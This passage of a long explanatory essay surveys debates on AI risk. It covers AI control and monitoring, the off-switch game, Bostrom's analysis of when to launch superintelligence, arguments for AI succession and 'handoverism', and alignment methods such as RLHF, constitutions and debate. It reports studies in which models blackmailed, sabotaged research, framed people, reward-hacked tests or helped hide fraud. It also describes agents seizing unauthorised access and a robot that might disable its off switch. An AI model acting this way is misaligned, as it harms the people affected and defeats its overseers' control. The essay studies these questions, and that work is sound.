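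This is why they think control can succeed even if nobody solves alignment. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would become a rubber stamp or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from older kinds of engineering:

- audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a human when a system behaves unexpectedly;
- fail-safes, which return a faulty system to a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it passes a set limit;
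- "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of people's jobs. The guide says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

### Whether capability turns into power

Capability stays separate from power only while people decide how much power an AI gets. A system good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, as the July agents did, and one good enough at persuasion can talk people into giving it more. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Chance limits performance at such tasks, and they think trained people are already close to the limit.

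AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that there is no reason to put the limit there. The project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at almost everything. The paper points out that pundits were once the best forecasters known, until the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who beat them. Teams with better tools then beat lone superforecasters. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the best forecasters of the time for the best possible.

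The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects to comparing AI with "people who have AI", because every improvement in the machine then counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to the computer's speed. oliviahelens answers that protein structure prediction had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are further evidence that people were not near the limit in every field that matters.

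Slow adoption may also give less protection than the essay suggests. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that the users who matter most are governments, armed forces and AI companies. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model exists, with no customers to win over and few regulators to satisfy. Caution elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not help control a model used inside the company that built it.

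The group accepts audits and monitoring as a way to gain time with systems near human level, but expects them to fail against much stronger systems. It compares them to a good password, which keeps out ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also work hard to ensure their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of aligning an AI.

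The two sides also disagree about how to treat an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They want policymakers to reduce the uncertainty first, rather than multiply a guessed probability by an enormous loss. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 predicting a global pandemic also required unproven assumptions, and that waiting for proof was a mistake. The astronomers could wait because they knew the date of the possible impact, but nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen.

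Some critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, and the education writer Watters rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). The guide concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and stresses that AI's social effects are hard to predict.

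### How the thesis has moved

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. All five agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They doubt this will happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace.

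The signatories also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. None of them would let current AI run critical systems on its own. Their position is much more cautious than Belrose and Pope's. The signatories still disagree about whether other controls can make up for poor alignment once AI becomes superhuman. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail.

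Some of the statement's forecasts can already be checked. The signatories thought AI might master even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and it came close in 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. It counts against both camps. The guide had said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the normal-technology view, because the view is about AI's effects on society, not its capabilities. This is consistent, but it means that evidence against the view might arrive only when the effects appear.

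Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. The 2025 essay hardly discussed it. In the guide, they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. By November 2026 the two had founded a research organisation, STABL, that intends to measure progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

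The article places its position on a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives score high only on the first, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. People who want to protect existing professions and rules score high only on the second. Kapoor and colleagues score themselves high on both. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, they would ask how to make clinical trials faster, rather than promise quick cures or just observe that trials take years.

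The chart measures what people take seriously, so few would place themselves outside the corner that is high on both axes, and the AI Futures Project has itself argued about obstacles at length. The chart also leaves out control, since someone could score high on both axes and still expect people to lose control of AI. None of the article's four theses repeats the 2025 claim that people can stay in control without drastic measures. The article instead calls for serious institutional reform and a range of defences, with resilience central and alignment only one part.

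### Resilience

Resilience is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works, though at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. A government that relied on nonproliferation would therefore need ever stricter controls, and a single technical advance that made training cheaper could make all of them ineffective.

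Their main precedent is computer security. When the internet brought self-spreading malware, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and fixed faults faster, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Automated tools have outperformed humans at finding flaws for years, and because anyone could download them, defenders used them too. Against biological attacks, the two authors recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the original essay's proposals as four kinds of measures: protecting democratic institutions, building the expertise that defence requires, steps that help however AI develops, and steps that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

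Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption, which protects jobs, doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They also admit that governments have barely invested in resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, while an order to a few AI companies requires only one decision.

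Resilience suits harms that are survivable and leave time to learn. It helps much less against a permanent disaster, or against a system that works against its operators while they depend on it for defence. The few months of delay that restrictions can provide may also be more valuable than the essay implies, if defenders use them to fix the most exposed systems.

### Markets and liability

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, and two prominent executives objected. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm, so each has reason to move only as fast as it can train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. He said each company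 should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate.

Zuckerberg's argument relies on courts being able to trace the harm to a company and make it pay. Huang's relies on customers, who will avoid a product that harms them but have less reason to avoid one that harms strangers. Both mechanisms work reasonably well for ordinary defects. For example, a client will soon stop using a chatbot that loses their files.

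Liability laws work badly for the largest harms, and nobody could enforce them after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but that would require the kind of new law Huang thinks unnecessary.

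Competition weakens the incentive further. Altman, who supports slowing down, wrote on X that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs". A company that bears those costs alone may fall behind. Some executives who want AI under human control do not assume that it will stay there. Huamani reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "an immense challenge".

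### The off switch

A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes the last line of defence: "If you notice an AI manufacturing paper clips, pull the plug, please." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used game theory to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. In their game, a robot must decide whether to take an action whose value to a human is U. Its goal is to maximise U, but it does not know what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

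Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e | 6 − 10e |

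If the human judges perfectly, the robot gains 4 by waiting, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone even though nobody has told it to. If she makes mistakes, the gain shrinks, and it disappears at e = 0.4, where waiting and acting are both worth 2. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge and loses by waiting for anyone else.

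More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is at least one half, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p − e) more than acting. The robot therefore defers only if the human's chance of being wrong, e, is lower than its own, 1 − p. At p = 0.99, she must be wrong less than 1% of the time. This result is awkward for anyone who relies on the switch to control superhuman AI, because a more capable system will often have good reason to trust its own judgement over hers. Sometimes it should do so, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

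Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated doubt makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Critics at MIRI raised a related problem they call fully updated deference, in which a system that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

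Later papers relaxed some of the off-switch game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Even a perfectly rational human may then stop a good action because she cannot see why it is good, and a robot that expects this will sometimes act without asking.

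The most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and that it is unsure only about what that is. Giving a system this goal is a large part of the alignment problem. A system with some other goal would gain nothing from the human's judgement, so the theorem gives it no reason to wait. The game also assumes that the switch works and that pressing it loses only the value of the action. Once hospitals and power grids depend on a system, people may hesitate to switch it off even when they are sure it is misbehaving.

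## The view that superhuman AI should be welcomed

People welcome superhuman AI for two different reasons. Some expect it to cure diseases, end poverty and lengthen lives, so they count every year of delay as a loss. Others think it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over humanity's leading role, even if humans died out as a result. The first group would consider an AI that killed everyone the worst possible outcome, while the second group's judgment would depend on what kind of AI it was.

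### Benefits for people

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated the long exponential rise in computing power per dollar and predicted human-level AI by 2029. He expected a "singularity" by 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all humans combined. He expects people to merge with machines by connecting their brains to computers, so he doesn't think machines will push people aside. His 2029 date seemed eccentric in 2005 but looks reasonable now. However, the trend in computing power can only help predict when powerful machines will arrive, not whether they will treat people well.

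Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) promises a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because AI is not alive and has no motives. This is close to LeCun's argument that machines lack ambition, and Russell's reply about fetching the coffee applies here too. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder".

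Dario Amodei is as hopeful about medicine as Andreessen but thinks the danger is real. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he estimated that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He didn't expect this to happen immediately, because cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time. He also wrote that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. Someone can therefore share all of Andreessen's hopes and still want to wait, if waiting makes the benefits more likely.

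### The cost of delay

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay gives the average person a 0.75 per cent chance of missing its benefits.

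A delay can also make the launch safer. Let x be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and y the chance if the launch comes a year later. The average person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits is:

- 1 − x if the launch happens today;
- 0.9925 × (1 − y) if it happens in a year.

Waiting is better only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 × (1 − y) percentage points. If the risk today is 20 per cent, a year's work must bring it below about 19.4 per cent.

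Safety research can easily meet that condition if it is going well. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the first year cuts it to 18, which easily justifies waiting. Further delay remains worthwhile for about ten years, or slightly less if one allows for people getting older. By then the risk is about 7 per cent, and another year's delay would do more harm than good. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, however, the first year removes only 0.2 percentage points, and it is better to launch at once. So people can agree that deaths during a delay matter and still disagree about delaying, because they disagree about how large the danger is and how fast research reduces it.

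The average also obscures a conflict of interest between old and young people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so even a tiny gain in safety is worth waiting for. An 80-year-old's chance is roughly 5 per cent, so out of self-interest she should be far less willing to wait.

Bostrom also compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of extinction. This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. In the list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 50 per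 cent, well below that threshold, and Yudkowsky puts it at over 95 per cent, which is near it.

The result depends heavily on the hope that superintelligence will stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit under the same formula would be 33 per cent. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. Unlike the patient, however, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would refuse the risk.

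When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. For many settings he recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His model assumes that people face a constant risk of death before the launch. If they can expect to live 40 more years, that risk is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. The actual share is lower because most people alive are young or middle-aged, and most of their risk comes later. In the example that starts at 20 per cent, using a death rate of 2.5 per cent changes the best choice from a ten-year wait to an immediate launch.

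Counting future generations greatly lengthens the delay that a reduction in existential risk can justify. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling the universe loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years. If only people now alive count, the same cut would justify waiting about sixteen months.

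Even someone who counts future generations can't wait forever, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. For them, the yearly chance of that replaces the 0.75 per cent in the calculation. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the ten-year wait in the example becomes nearly thirty years.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive. In a note that opens the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the other perspective too, and stresses that the best date depends on important factors he left out. He therefore does not offer the 97 per cent figure as a verdict on what humanity should do.

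### AI as humanity's successor

All these calculations treat the end of humanity as a loss, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was less sure that it would be. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future robots as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow their makers. He thought people should accept this, much as parents accept that their children will replace them. He also imagined copying human minds into computers so that some people could join the robots.

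Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on training machines by trial and reward, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. He also asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, is more selective. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. One can hold this view without wanting companies to go faster. Faggella favours international coordination over a race, because a system built in a hurry might be neither conscious nor able to develop in this way.

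Larry Page's version of this view led to a famous quarrel with Elon Musk. Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* that the two argued late into the night at a party, and that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that Musk first took an interest in AI to fight Page's view, but now seems to accept it. Musk calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main one.) Teslo, a scientist and writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, has overheard people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though she doesn't think the view is common.

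### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, lies between the two kinds of welcome. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The term "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into reducing existential risk. Supporters of e/acc think the risk from AI is negligible, and that many competing AI systems would in any case be safer than a few that governments control. Andreessen and other investors added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

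The movement wants cheap energy, fast growth and less regulation. Its founders also want intelligence to spread through the universe and use ever more energy, and they don't particularly care whether that intelligence is biological. Supporters who care only about growth largely agree with Andreessen, while those who see the human body as a passing stage are closer to Moravec.

The founders support their programme with physics. Jeremy England, a physicist, has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself in ways that use up more of that energy, and that life may have begun this way. The founders infer that the universe has a direction and that people ought to help it along. Even if England is right, this does not follow. A star uses up far more energy than any civilisation without thinking, so the tendency doesn't specially favour minds. A physical tendency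 also doesn't create a duty to further it, just as gravity doesn't make it wrong to fly aeroplanes.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. A third group would try to become such machines themselves. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, because afterwards they would certainly lose. De Garis expected a war late this century to kill billions, yet he largely sympathized with the Cosmists. His forecast assumes that no political compromise will work. He did identify why compromise may be difficult, because a Terran who accepts delay today can't be sure of another chance to object.

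### Three premises and the replies to them

The case for succession combines three claims:

- a being's moral value does not depend on its species;
- AI minds could have more of whatever gives a life value;
- replacement is natural or unavoidable.

Many philosophers would accept the first claim, at least in part. Peter Singer made a similar argument about animals, that a being's suffering matters whatever kind of being it is. If an AI could suffer, it would be hard to explain why being made of silicon should make its suffering matter less. But this shows only that an AI's interests would count alongside human ones. Human interests would still count, so the prospect of happier AIs would not justify displacing people.

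People alive today have also not consented to being replaced by AI. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent, and Teslo raises the question of consent about plans to put AI in charge. A defender of succession can answer that no generation consents to the next one. That answer works for a slow succession in which people live out their lives and choose to have fewer children, but not for one in which a few companies build something that kills or dispossesses everyone else.

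The second claim is plausible if machines can be conscious. A digital mind could run faster than a brain, live much longer and make copies of itself, and it might feel pleasures that no human can. But nobody knows whether an AI has any experiences. According to some theories, the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, while integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because developers train it on human descriptions of experience. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that a technologically advanced civilisation might contain nobody to enjoy it.

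This uncertainty doesn't refute the successor view outright. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the successors would be conscious, and that their lives would then contain ten times as much value as human lives. Their expected value would still be twice that of human lives. Someone who maximises expected value might accept that gamble, despite an 80 per cent chance of leaving a universe with no value. Even this person should prefer to wait if research might settle the question, since the replacement could still happen later and would be irreversible once it did. Even a conscious successor might have a poor life if it spent eternity making paperclips, and Faggella's second condition is partly meant to exclude such a successor.

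Sutton has defended the third claim in four steps: humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should develop, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. The last step is the least certain, because the cleverest people do not run most countries and power also depends on who already holds it. But competition makes the prediction hard to dismiss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes the cheaper or better choice in the economy, government and culture, that need disappears, and those who keep humans involved lose out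 to those who don't.

Kulveit and colleagues thus expect something close to what Sutton expects, but they call it an existential catastrophe. Predicting an outcome is different from judging it to be good. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry misses this distinction. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he described a tacit agreement that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An AI developer similarly told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other. Believing an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about, because people rarely resist what they think nobody can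 stop. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that talk of inevitability suits technology leaders who present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Many people who want humanity to survive still expect AI to take charge. Teslo calls this view "handoverism", meaning that people survive but trust AI to direct their future. In an essay she discusses, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were first convinced that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever establish this.

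On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios turned the question into a public quarrel between companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions. She connected the view to several of Amodei's earlier remarks:

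- people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI;
- democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first;
- AI systems may lead research projects and give orders to human scientists;
- in one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

Mills also said he thinks people will often want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. Other executives had publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

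Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that a possible gain in efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used that month about a gradual handover. He described his view on automating tasks as "mixed". He thought some deployments might have to slow down to protect jobs, and that AI should not build its own successors with too little supervision.

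He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the site stood by its report, which had covered Anthropic's response at length.

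Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the remarks that Mills collected, since driving a car, firing a weapon and running a laboratory are all tasks, however serious. Deciding who receives society's resources is much closer to government, but Amodei had raised that only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address the earlier remarks. He did point to other essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing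 that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it.

It may also be hard to delegate tasks to AI without handing over government as well. A council that lets AI assess benefit claims, plan roads and draft its budget has delegated only tasks, but its members may soon be approving decisions they can't judge. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through many such steps, without ever voting for it. Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, and writing code is part of building the next model.

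Mowshowitz thinks the executives who reject a handover have no workable alternative. He considers every other plan he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

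## The view that safety is an engineering problem that can be solved

Many safety researchers think people can have superhuman AI without handing the future over to it. They agree that such a system would be dangerous by default, but they expect technical work to make it safe in time, much as engineers learned to make air travel safe. They don't claim to have done so yet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements in Anthropic's models but calls the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

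Researchers commonly divide the work into three parts:

- specification: developers have to express what they want in a form that training can use. If they reward a system for passing software tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests;
- generalisation: good behaviour has to carry over to situations that training did not cover. A system that is honest in conversation may not be honest when it runs a company's email account;
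- oversight: developers have to judge work they can't check themselves. Nobody can read a million lines of code closely, and training rewards only what the judges notice.

None of the main methods covers all three.

### Training on human preferences

Some goals are easier to recognise than to define. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like one. About 900 comparisons were enough. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became the standard way to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. It has three steps:

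1. The language model writes two answers to a request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the preference model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A leads by 2 points, it should win about 88 per cent of the time.
3. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original.

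RLHF mainly helps with specification. Kutasov and colleagues show how badly it can generalise. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, most of the safety data came from ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. That was enough while people mostly used Claude to chat. But when the researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

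The preference model could not fix this. When the researchers used its scores to select extra training examples, the results were worse than when a language model selected them. The researchers think the scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such settings.

RLHF also does not solve the problem of oversight, because it rewards whatever the human judges like. If they miss confident mistakes and enjoy flattery, training will produce more of both.

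### Training on written principles

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human choices with a list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and a model also compares answers. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites this as evidence that principles can stand in for continuous human judgement. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much fuller constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the document explains the reasons behind its instructions. The document itself, *Claude’s Constitution*, warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

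Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training works better when the examples include reasons for good behaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning behind each decision, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent.

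The best results came from training data that looked much less like the test. This data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never had to act. Training on 3 million tokens (small pieces of text) of these conversations cut misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, while the test-like examples had needed 85 million. Having Claude rewrite every reply to fit the constitution was the important step, and without it the rate was 19 per cent.

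In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging evidence of generalisation because the training had so little in common with the test. Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

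Even a score of zero would not prove that a model is safe, because a model that misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. In simulations reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), leading models from several companies still sabotaged work or helped to hide fraud.

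The method may also have side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes three versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, each trained on a different kind of constitution. These versions answered at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and none became egregiously misaligned. But the share of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1 per cent to between 15 and 40.5 per cent. The version whose rules were grounded in values had the highest share, which counts against the theory that giving reasons helps. The study suggests that Anthropic's results may not transfer to every model, but it doesn't refute them, because subtle misalignment is hard to measure and a small model may react differently from a large one.

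### Helping people judge

Two proposals from 2018 address oversight. In iterated amplification, people break a hard task into pieces they can check, then use AI trained on those pieces to help supervise harder tasks. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Its proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

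Real debaters and judges make mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 507 people in all. They picked ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

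A comparison group heard from a single AI adviser, a setup meant to represent how people judge answers in RLHF. The group's accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but the change was not significant.

Debate improved people's accuracy, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better, reaching 65.3 per cent with a weighted vote. Companies would need AI judges because people can't read enough debates to train a large model, but AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

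The comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because the researchers told the adviser which statement to defend, and half the time it was the false one. A real adviser would normally give the answer it thought correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which structured help gave human judges no overall advantage. It also found no published case where people using such a method did better than people who simply consulted a modern frontier model. That standard is hard to meet when the model is usually right, but oversight is most important when the model is wrong or dishonest.

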